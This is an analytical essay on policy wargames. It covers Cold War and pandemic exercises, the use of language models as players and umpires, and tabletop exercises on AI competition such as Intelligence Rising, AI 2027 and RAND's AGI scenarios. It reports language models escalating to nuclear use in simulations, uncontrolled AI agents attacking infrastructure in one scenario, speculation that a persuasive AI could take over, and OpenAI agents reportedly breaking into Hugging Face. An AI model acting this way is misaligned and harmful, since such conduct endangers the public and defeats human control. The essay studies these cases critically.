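The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the Sigma games between 1962 and 1967 to explore a war in Vietnam. In the first game of 1964, three teams, each of about 15 people, played two moves, according to the archive entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. The umpires ruled by their own judgement.

*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes wargames in which the American side bombed North Vietnam to try to break its will, the bombing failed, and the war dragged on. The lesson recorded after the 1962 game was that any American troops sent in "will be there for some time". Later games, with different players, rules and scenarios, ended much the same way.

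The players included some of the most powerful people in Washington, and the games did influence a few. John McCone, director of the CIA, and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, both wrote that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks when a recent wargame had shown that they wouldn't work. But Ball had doubted the war since 1961, so the game may have given him an argument more than a new opinion.

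There is no comparable evidence that the games changed policy. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to President Johnson. A later game ran from 26 to 30 July 1965, according to the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. On 28 July, while the game was still under way, Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

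General Curtis LeMay and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, dismissed the games as biased, partly because they thought the games gave too little weight to air power. They were wrong about the war, but their objection had some merit. They disagreed with Ball about whether bombing would work, and in the games the umpires decided that. Someone who believed in bombing learned only that the umpires did not. In 1966 the American team and the umpires were still arguing about the effects of bombing.

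The Hoover Institution adds that the games accurately predicted the dates on which the United States would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang. I give this little weight, because the players included officials who helped make such decisions, and people remember the games that got the dates right.

### Proud Prophet and Cygnus

In the 1983 wargame Proud Prophet, senior American officials and officers played out a war with the Soviet Union that ended in a huge nuclear exchange. Paul Bracken, a strategist and the game's chronicler, later wrote that the experience led the Reagan administration to drop ideas such as limited nuclear strikes from its thinking and rhetoric.

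The evidence for this is thin. The Pentagon has declassified the official report, but with heavy redactions. *War Room* bases its account mainly on a newspaper article and two sources from people who took part, Bracken's book and an interview with Phillip Karber, who helped to create and run the game. Reagan did soften his tone towards Moscow in early 1984, but other events may also have influenced him. By then Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that he wrote had left him greatly depressed. Insiders assert that the game influenced policy, and they may well be right.

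Cygnus, a British exercise, left better records. Over three days in October 2016, about 950 people from ministries, the health service and local bodies acted out the worst weeks of a flu pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and made 22 recommendations, so the public inquiry into Covid-19 could check what had happened to each one. Officials had completed eight by June 2020. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken up much of the staff time.

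Cygnus therefore had a documented but small influence. Its designers assumed that the virus would spread through the whole population, so players practised coping with mass illness and death and hardly considered how to stop transmission. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had no worked-out plan for lockdowns or mass testing. Completing all 22 recommendations would have helped, but mainly with coping with mass illness and death rather than stopping transmission.

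### Wargames as experiments

Each of these games was run only once or a few times, so nobody can separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the particular players. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argue that researchers can use wargames to collect evidence about decisions that rarely or never occur in reality. Researchers then have to run the same game many times, change one feature between runs and compare what the players do. They usually have to simplify the game, which gives them more control but makes it less realistic.

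Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer did this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), with 580 players. Teams acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. The vulnerable teams mostly didn't fire first, although many strategists had feared that a vulnerable side would do so before it lost the ability to fire at all. The greater danger seemed to come from teams that were confident in their own cyber weapon and used it.

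One game couldn't have produced this finding, which went against a common intuition. But because players decided in teams, the researchers had far fewer than 580 independent results, and those were spread over several versions of the game.

Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and colleagues aimed for a larger scale with SIGNAL, an online game in which three players run rival countries, not all of which have nuclear weapons. The researchers can change the arsenals, for instance by adding low-yield weapons, and see whether players become more willing to use them. Anyone with a browser can play, which makes large samples practical but brings in people who have never sat in a crisis meeting.

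Schneider and her colleagues recruited heavily from the military, government and industry, so their players resemble real decision-makers more closely than SIGNAL's do. It is still unclear whether this difference matters. Kertzer's comparisons suggest that students are tolerable stand-ins on most questions, but experience probably helps most in reading an opponent.

Careful experiments are also unusual. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say that most of the games they reviewed that were labeled analytic lacked adequate statistics and control runs. Even a good experiment of this kind measures how people behave during the game, not whether they behave differently a month later, which is what a training game is for.

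### How a game can mislead

A designer decides what players can do, what they know and what they are trying to achieve, and any of these choices can settle the result before play begins. The flu in Cygnus is one example. League and Dawson mention a subtler one, that games push players towards action. Someone who has given up a day to play wants to do something, whereas real leaders often wait. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports a hypothesis by the political scientist John Emery that highly abstract computer games encourage escalation because they hide the harm a conflict does to people.

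Umpires have as much power as designers. When Prussian officers took up wargames in the 1820s, they settled each clash with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the tables were too slow. Epstein explains the terms that came from this split. In rigid adjudication the rules determine the outcome, in free adjudication the umpire does, and in semi-rigid adjudication the umpire may overrule the rules. He also cites Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist, who argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player because everyone else has to act within the world the adjudicator describes. GAO heard of a research centre that didn't know enough about certain underwater capabilities to rule properly on players' moves, so players in such a game may have learned something false without any way to notice.

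A game also makes one sequence of events vivid, and people tend to mistake vivid events for likely ones. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and others the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion followed by a break in relations cannot be more likely than a break in relations for any reason. A wargame adds many more details. If a game reaches catastrophe in five steps, each with a 60 per cent chance, the whole sequence has a chance of about 8 per cent, but players who have lived through it may think it likelier.

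The people who sponsor or run a wargame can also bias it. Officials and contractors told GAO that all wargames are somewhat vulnerable to bias, including designs that lead to a foregone conclusion. Military staff may want to spare their own commanders embarrassment, and contractors may want to please a client who could hire them again. One military command suspected that an aerospace company was using a wargame to promote systems it sold. CNAS's *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022) criticizes reports based on bad data and shaped by institutional and personal bias. An AI company that ran a game for ministers would have similar temptations, whether it favored or opposed regulation.

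Outsiders can seldom check any of this, because most Pentagon games are classified. Pentagon staff struggle too. GAO found that the department's central store of wargame reports was incomplete and that some officials didn't know it existed. None of the armed services had standard training or qualifications for the people who run games. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's ten recommendations. A few years earlier, a commentary in War on the Rocks had observed that after five years of renewed enthusiasm for wargames, nobody knew whether the department's were working.

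### The defenders' reply

Experienced wargamers accept most of these criticisms but say that critics expect the wrong thing from wargames. The officials GAO interviewed said that wargames don't predict outcomes and that no single game should justify a major decision. They recommended a series of games, combined with live exercises, computer models and other research. For example, the Navy's May 2022 supply game, which had more than 200 players, was the second of three, and its designers built it on the results of the first and of two related games.

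Panda and Reddie add that for some problems, nothing works better than a game. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a war using their arsenals, so there is no record of one to study. They value games for showing how and why players reach their decisions, which players discuss in the debrief, as well as for the decisions themselves. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further and says professional games are used to study processes more than results, although headlines focus on how the games ended. The economist Thomas Schelling, who designed games for the Pentagon, made perhaps the best argument for them. He said that nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent can supply those things.

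I find this convincing for analytic games but less so for training. The sponsor of an analytic game can read the reports of several games and discount the odd one out, but a minister who plays once has only one vivid experience to learn from. Becca Wasser, who ran the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Gordon in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* that participants can come away with different lessons. A debrief can narrow those differences, but if the umpires were wrong, it will move players toward the wrong lesson.

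### Language models as players and umpires

Many of these problems are partly about money. Most awards from the Pentagon's wargaming fund are between $200,000 and $500,000, and senior people are hard to assemble even once. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can play the same game hundreds of times. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that wider access to such tools would also bring more varied ideas into foreign policy.

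Language models have a reputation for aggression as wargame players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Schneider and five co-authors put five models into simulated conflicts. All of them escalated in some form, they tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

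How far a model escalated could depend heavily on the game's set-up. The median peak on Payne's escalation scale for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was about 850 in both. On this scale, 725 is an expanded nuclear campaign and 950 is a final nuclear warning.

League and Dawson at first couldn't reproduce the escalation. Their two invented nuclear powers had a border dispute, chose their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the result was nuclear war. With three versions and a few runs of each, League and Dawson don't claim to know whether the instruction or the model was the cause. But the result is also a warning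 for human games, because a designer who gives a player a card that says "reach advanced AI first" may be determining how the game ends.

Panda and Reddie think that using games between language models to learn about human conflict is a category error, because those games produce data about models. They suspect that the models escalate because strategists have written far more about threats than about backing down. Cohen objects that human players forget things, hold grudges and fear for the survival of whatever they represent, and that these traits help a game resemble a real conflict. A leader who practises against a language model playing Beijing learns how that model plays Beijing, and nobody has shown how closely that matches what Beijing would do.

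The case for using models as umpires is better, because it matters more that an umpire is consistent than that it is human. Epstein tested this on 378 moves from nine runs of a game about the break-in at Hugging Face. Each player states the odds that a move will succeed, and the umpire turns them into a target number for a roll of a 20-sided die. A move succeeds half the time with a target of 11 and 40 per cent of the time with a target of 13, so small changes in judgement can reverse a result. Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed and changed only the umpire.

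When an AI umpire could set targets freely, running it a second time reversed 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes. When it started from the rulebook's number and adjusted it, the figure fell to 3 to 6 per cent. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. One of the game's published conclusions rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed each time an umpire ruled again.

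Epstein measured consistency and makes no claim about which rulings were right. An umpire that always applies the same mistaken rule would do very well on his test. Still, human umpires can't easily rule twice on the same game without remembering the first ruling, so AI makes this check possible.

Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue in *Position* that no wargame using language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without a safety case, meaning a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that use. One reason is that the model's words determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Another is that a game can disguise who really made a decision. They would use such games today only to stress-test the AI systems themselves. This is a firmer stance than that of Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 100 studies of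 AI in wargames in *Shall We Play a Game?* and recommended ways to use it safely.

I think Matlin's rule applies at least partly to training games, even though they don't feed directly into policy. We train leaders because their intuitions will shape policy later, when no one is auditing those intuitions.

Less ambitious uses avoid most of the difficulty. Panda and Reddie suggest models could draft news reports between rounds, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and help a team think through what its opponent might do. The CIA tried something similar on a very small scale in *Snow Globe* (2025). Six human players worked with AI agents that each had a set temperament, and the preliminary findings were favourable.

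## What have exercises about AI competition shown so far?

Most games about AI competition date from 2020 or later. Their players have included members of Congress, former deputy secretaries and AI researchers. The people who run the games have published a lot about what players said and did, but almost nothing about whether playing improved anyone's judgement.

The games differ in how much the players can change. In Intelligence Rising and an exercise by the AI Futures Project, players run rival governments and companies, and their moves shape the next turn. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs tabletop exercises in which players discuss a crisis that RAND has written in advance.

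### Intelligence Rising

Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed Intelligence Rising to let decision-makers test their assumptions about how AI might develop, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The exercise comes in five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play and a board game for teaching.

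A full session takes four to five hours. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the usual setup as four teams, some playing governments such as China and the United States and others technology companies. Each team has scores for things like budget, hard power and soft power.

In each turn, a team first divides its talent among research projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which results lead to further results and new products. The team then takes two policy actions, which use up some of its budget or influence. Rules that the designers set beforehand mostly determine the results of research, while the facilitator decides the outcomes of policy actions.

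TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes the world's most advanced chips.

The ruling is plausible, and a player who had thought of export controls as purely economic would learn something from it. But the lesson came from the moderator, and another moderator might think that an embargo would push China to build its own factories and avoid a war in the meantime. Players in that session would come away equally confident of nearly the opposite.

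### What the facilitators remember

The main evidence about the game comes from *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Written notes exist for only 17 of them, so the paper relies on memory for the other 26. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement questioned the game's three senior facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper.

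They remember the companies generally falling into a race. Company teams stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers told Axios that they had grown more worried about this over time.

Teams reached some international agreements, though these were often fragile, and not every game became a race to disaster. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and a sudden crisis could change the direction of AI development. Misinformation and bias caused problems long before any team had very powerful AI. The facilitators also stress that the games varied widely, which is a reason not to treat any one session as a forecast.

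The forty-three games had changing players and far outnumber the Pentagon's handful of Sigma games on Vietnam, so a recurring pattern probably doesn't depend on one reckless player. It could still depend on the game's design. Every group used a technology tree by the same designers and played roles that set companies and countries against each other, which makes racing the natural way to play. Similarly, League and Dawson's language models fought a nuclear war only after one side had orders to prevail.

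This evidence supports claims little more precise than "generally", "often" and "sometimes". Without notes from most of the games, nobody can say whether military action came up in four of them or in 20. Facilitators, like players, are likely to remember games that ended in war better than those that ended less dramatically.

Events in 2026 only partly match the patterns seen in the game. Jacob Coxon complained that Anthropic and OpenAI, which both talk about safety a good deal, were racing irresponsibly, and this is close to what the facilitators saw. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model and move staff to safety work fits poorly, because company teams in the game tended to do the reverse in private. No government has used its armed forces to attack a rival's AI programme.

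The elicitation specialist also asked the three facilitators, who had seen the game most often, how running it had changed their own views of AI strategy. This may be the question in the paper that comes closest to being about learning. Unlike ordinary players, who get one afternoon, the facilitators have had something like the long practice that Kahneman and Klein require, although their feedback came from a game world they had built themselves.

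Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that the game exposes players to the complexity and uncertainty of governing AI, and it very likely does. They cite a before-and-after evaluation of players by Mani and colleagues as forthcoming, but two years later it still seems to be unpublished.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, developed its exercise while writing its scenario *AI 2027*, and held about 25 tabletop exercises before publishing the scenario in April 2025. Players take roles such as the US president, China's leadership, the head of the leading AI company and the AI systems themselves. They say what they do over the next few months of game time, and the facilitator works out what happens as a result.

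Unlike the other exercises, this one has someone play the AI, which provides the kind of inventive opponent that Schelling valued.

The game starts about nine months before the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A player who wants to build chip factories or negotiate a detailed treaty will run out of time, and may conclude that such measures are useless, when the problem is that they had to begin five years earlier.

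Two runs with different starting assumptions show how much the set-up can affect the outcome. In one, called Plan A, the United States proposes a deal to China. If the talks fail, the United States can probably still win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, while China would lose. China was therefore ready to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It drew up a counterproposal, but even economic partners like Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

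The other run, Optimal China, starts with an American side that doesn't much care about the risk of an AI takeover. China can then be ahead on safety and put everything it has into catching up in computing power, and still be stuck, because it has nothing to offer the Americans if they aren't worried. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, though the late start gave it little time.

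An American official who played only Plan A might conclude that Beijing will sign an agreement if Washington asks, while one who played only Optimal China might conclude that Beijing hardly matters. Both lessons follow from assumptions built into the exercises about how far ahead the United States is and how much its leaders fear their own AI systems. People disagree about those assumptions. Playing both versions in turn would be more useful than playing either alone, because the player could see which assumption changed the ending.

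Players have also concluded that a very persuasive AI could effectively take over the world early in the game. Nobody knows whether AI will become that persuasive, but the facilitator has to assume an answer for the game to continue. After four hours, players may no longer think of it as an assumption.

There is also some circularity, because the exercises informed the scenario in which people now play. If a new group of players ends up close to the published scenario, that is weak evidence for it, since the result may only reflect how well the facilitators know it.

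### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In their account of four sessions, Smith, Boudreaux and two colleagues explain why RAND uses crisis exercises. They argue that the effects of AGI are so uncertain that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect that policy will more probably develop in response to particular incidents, which officials can at least prepare for.

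*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 people, who do no preparation. They play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players read a briefing, question an expert, discuss options that their fictional staff have drawn up, and agree on advice for the president.

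In the second turn, the crisis usually worsens, and the players review their advice from the first. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare notes from several sessions to identify the questions the advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they wanted someone to write.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and machinery across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in game time, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through networks worldwide, and have begun to take over factories.

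Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected of the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent a Chinese attack elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

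This led some players to look for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting military communications. Others asked whether the government could switch off selected machines at all. Many robots come from foreign manufacturers, and an attacker who controls a robot's software may also control its off switch, so some players wanted physical switches.

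The main finding of RAND's exercise, that the government must be able to identify an attacker quickly, partly reflects the exercise's design. The scenario hid the attacker's identity and the facilitator invited players to discuss it, so they were very likely to find it important. Their finding that the possible responses conflict with one another is more informative, because they worked that out for themselves.

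### Who played, and what they practised

Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, 7 were current or former principals, 10 were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. One session had 11 analysts, 9 of them junior, and one official. Only the last session consisted entirely of current and former officials.

Smith and colleagues found that participants in all four sessions raised several of the same concerns, including who was responsible and whether more attacks would follow. That fits Kertzer's finding that elites and other people usually respond alike, but RAND changed the scenario slightly between sessions and didn't compare the groups.

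RAND also chose players largely because they or their agencies already worked on AI, or because they had shown an interest in it, so its results can't show how an uninterested minister would react. World Climate's researchers could at least look separately at the people who had been required to attend.

Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that the team had run 52 sessions, using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that is about 13 players a session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers and others for disruption by advanced AI.

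Girven compares the exercises to the feedback that keeps a machine under control. The comparison fits RAND's researchers, who get more notes from each session, but the players get much less feedback. The second turn is the same whether they advised caution or war in the first, so they never see what their advice would have caused. Players who guessed wrong about the attacker do find out, and that might make them slower to blame China next time.

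Each scenario takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players are told to assume that technology and world politics haven't changed much beyond what the scenario describes. This is practical, because players can't be briefed on an entirely different world in ten minutes. But even at the pace that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected in spring 2026, the length of task that AI can complete would grow three- to sixfold in that time. Players therefore see one sudden leap in AI in an otherwise largely unchanged world, which is close to how people with exponential growth bias already picture the future.

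### When advice follows the players' own views

RAND's closest scenario to an AI race is Two Moonshots, which it ran six times. American intelligence first reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on their view of first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit to the first country to reach AGI. Players who believed in a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. This belief also influenced how seriously players took options that would help American developers but make relations with China less stable.

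The players also disagreed about safety. Those who thought falling behind China was a bigger danger than AI itself recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's, while those who worried more about AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

These findings help researchers see where players disagree, but they are less encouraging about the exercise as training. The players probably held these views before the sessions, though RAND didn't publish an earlier survey that could confirm it. Players could hear good arguments against first-mover advantage in all six sessions, but the exercise couldn't show anyone that they were mistaken, because it ends after the second turn, before the advantage has had time to appear or fail to appear.

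Players also had to decide whether to believe the company, since it claimed to have reached AGI while asking for help. Many wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They debated what was holding companies back, often favoured investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The summary of results doesn't show how many would still have favoured these measures if the company had turned out to be exaggerating.

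### The 2026 exercises

Viral Uplift, RAND's scenario about biological weapons, had 119 players in ten sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI, while several countries and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their first priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

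Players asked for cyber defence in the cyberattack scenario and for disease surveillance in the pandemic scenario. Each request is sensible, but a government that budgeted this way would let RAND's choice of scenario set its priorities. To help a treasury compare capabilities, an exercise would need to have players face both threats with a single budget.

RAND Europe, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, ran three table-top exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. According to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to launch large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

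In the first turn, the officials had some power over FlowGPT's developer, but using it meant admitting a failure and harming a company they had promoted as a national champion. The second turn introduced a competitor with equally capable AI and few safety constraints. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it, and any pressure the government had put on FlowGPT's developer no longer protected anyone.

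One of the clearest lessons about deployment from any of the exercises is that regulators often learn to control the market leader, but their control lasts only as long as its lead over whoever releases the technology for free. The officials could discover this within two hours because the scenario put the two turns back to back. In reality, months would pass between them, and a minister might take credit for the first before the second came.

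The officials also spent time arguing over whether they were facing a national crisis or just unusually severe cybercrime. They concluded that governments should agree beforehand on the thresholds for a crisis. They could not independently measure the model's risks and had to rely on what the developer told them, so they wanted technical experts of their own.

Players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency asked for much the same ability to examine AI systems. Because they agreed across different stories and countries, this request is more believable than those that followed a single scenario. The agreement isn't fully independent evidence, though, since RAND wrote every scenario and led the analysis each time.

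### Exercises by governments and companies

The public knows least about the exercises closest to senior decision-makers. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, organised a simulation in the White House Situation Room of an AI arms race between the United States and China. The news digest *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that it covered trade wars, real wars and the possible arrival of AGI, and that its details and results are classified. The United States imposed strict controls on chip exports to China the same year. The simulation may have contributed to that decision, arisen from the same worries, or been unrelated.

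Canada has been more open. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 on AI scenarios and national security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as preliminary, but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because they are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon. A day of discussion is weak support for that recommendation, though it may be right for other reasons.

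The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had a narrower aim. In June 2024, it brought together more than 50 government and industry specialists for a four-hour exercise on a security incident involving AI systems. In January 2025, it published a guide to how companies and agencies should share information after such an incident. A narrow goal like this is easier to reach and check than better intuitions about the AI race.

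CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the Washington think tank ran on 21 July for members of two House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A bipartisan group of members played the US government in a scenario that began in summer 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

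Training the agent on what China has done is better than asking a general chatbot to play Xi Jinping, because it should make the agent's choice of targets and methods more realistic. But past hacking is a much poorer guide to how China's leaders would react to an American offer to slow down, because they have never received one that they took seriously.

AI companies run exercises too. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range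 of scenarios but said these were "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

The planners assumed that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly after such an event and would struggle, because slowing data centre construction could hurt a fragile economy and people could still download many capable models. Curi says the work focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can shape the laws politicians turn to afterwards.

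The companies' disaster exercises, as Curi describes them, begin after the disaster. Executives practice dealing with angry senators, but not deciding how many weeks to test the model that caused it. The companies should rehearse disasters, but they would learn more about that decision if they also simulated the weeks before one several times, with different release dates.

### What the exercises measured

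Nearly all the published results are organisers' records of what players said during the exercises. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident similar to RAND's rogue-agent scenario but much milder. Some officials who had to respond may have played that scenario a year earlier, and others presumably hadn't. Nobody seems to have checked whether those who had played it responded better.

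World Climate appears in the last row of the table for comparison.

| Exercise | Does it model change over time? | Are outcomes calculated or judged? | Control group? | Is learning tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Yes, over several turns | Research mostly by rule, politics by the facilitator | No | Evaluation cited as forthcoming in 2024, apparently still unpublished |
| AI Futures Project | Yes, over the last months before superintelligence | Judged by the facilitator | No | No published test |
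| RAND's Day After AGI, including the European sessions | One jump between two turns | Neither, since RAND writes the second turn beforehand | No | No, only notes on the discussion |
| CIGI, CISA, CSIS and OpenAI | Through a written scenario, where details are public | Little published | None known | None known |
| World Climate | Yes, to the year 2100 | Calculated by a climate model | No | Yes, by surveys before and after |

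## Which parts of AI competition are known well enough to simulate?

A simulator calculates what a facilitator would otherwise decide, so its designer has to put a number on every stock, delay and feedback loop. Good numbers exist for some of these, but the designer would have to invent the others, and users couldn't tell from the screen which ones were invented.

In the table below, a quantity is "measured" if somebody has counted or timed it, "estimated" if researchers infer it from other data, and "guessed" if it rests on judgement alone.

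| | Measured | Estimated | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | The largest data centres; flaws found but not yet fixed | Chips in operation; algorithmic knowledge; research labour | Undiscovered flaws; the public trust that an accident would destroy |
| Delays | From a law's signing to its first effect | From a chip's sale to its first use | From an incident to its discovery; the testing time that a company would give up |
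| Loops | None | Revenue pays for computing power; AI speeds up AI research | A rival's release shortens testing; incidents bring regulation |

### Chips and data centres

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to the research group Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI can't yet tell whether this is a real slowdown or a lull between generations of chips.

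Quarterly sales add to the total computing power that companies have, which grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The total grew at nearly the same rate as sales, as it should while sales grow by a constant percentage.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold chips equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which about 16 million were running. The difference comes from assuming that a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation. If it takes two quarters and growth is a steady 2.5-fold a year, fewer than 13 million were running. The chips sold but not yet running are like the beer in transit that Sterman's players failed to count.

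A race simulator needs each company's share of computing power more than the world total, and the shares are less certain. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Cloud companies own nearly all of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that one decision about how to classify computing power could change a developer's figure by 10 to 25 per cent.

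Individual data centres are easier to track because buildings of that size are hard to hide. The largest held the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centre's capacity has doubled every seven months.

### Algorithms and researchers

Algorithmic knowledge is what developers know about getting more out of the same chips. Researchers measure it by how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach the same capability, and their estimates differ widely.

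An older estimate by Ho and colleagues puts algorithmic progress at threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, counting only the first phase of training. Epoch AI estimates about sixfold a year, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on one scale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. This estimate tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, so it measures how fast followers catch up, not how fast the leader advances.

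The difference is very large for a race. According to Parrack, the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. Suppose a rival with a ninth of the leader's computing power wants to match the leader's current best model, and the rival's computing power stays constant.

| Less computing power needed each year | Time to match today's best model |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 24 months |
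| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 9.5 months |
| 60-fold | 6.5 months |

The calculation divides log 9 by the log of the yearly gain. It ignores theft and chip exports, and it assumes the rival has the same algorithms as everyone else. Even so, the designer's choice of row largely determines whether the leader in the simulator can pause for six months without losing its lead.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that computing power is no longer a sufficient guide to capability. California's law on frontier AI uses the same figure to decide which models it covers.

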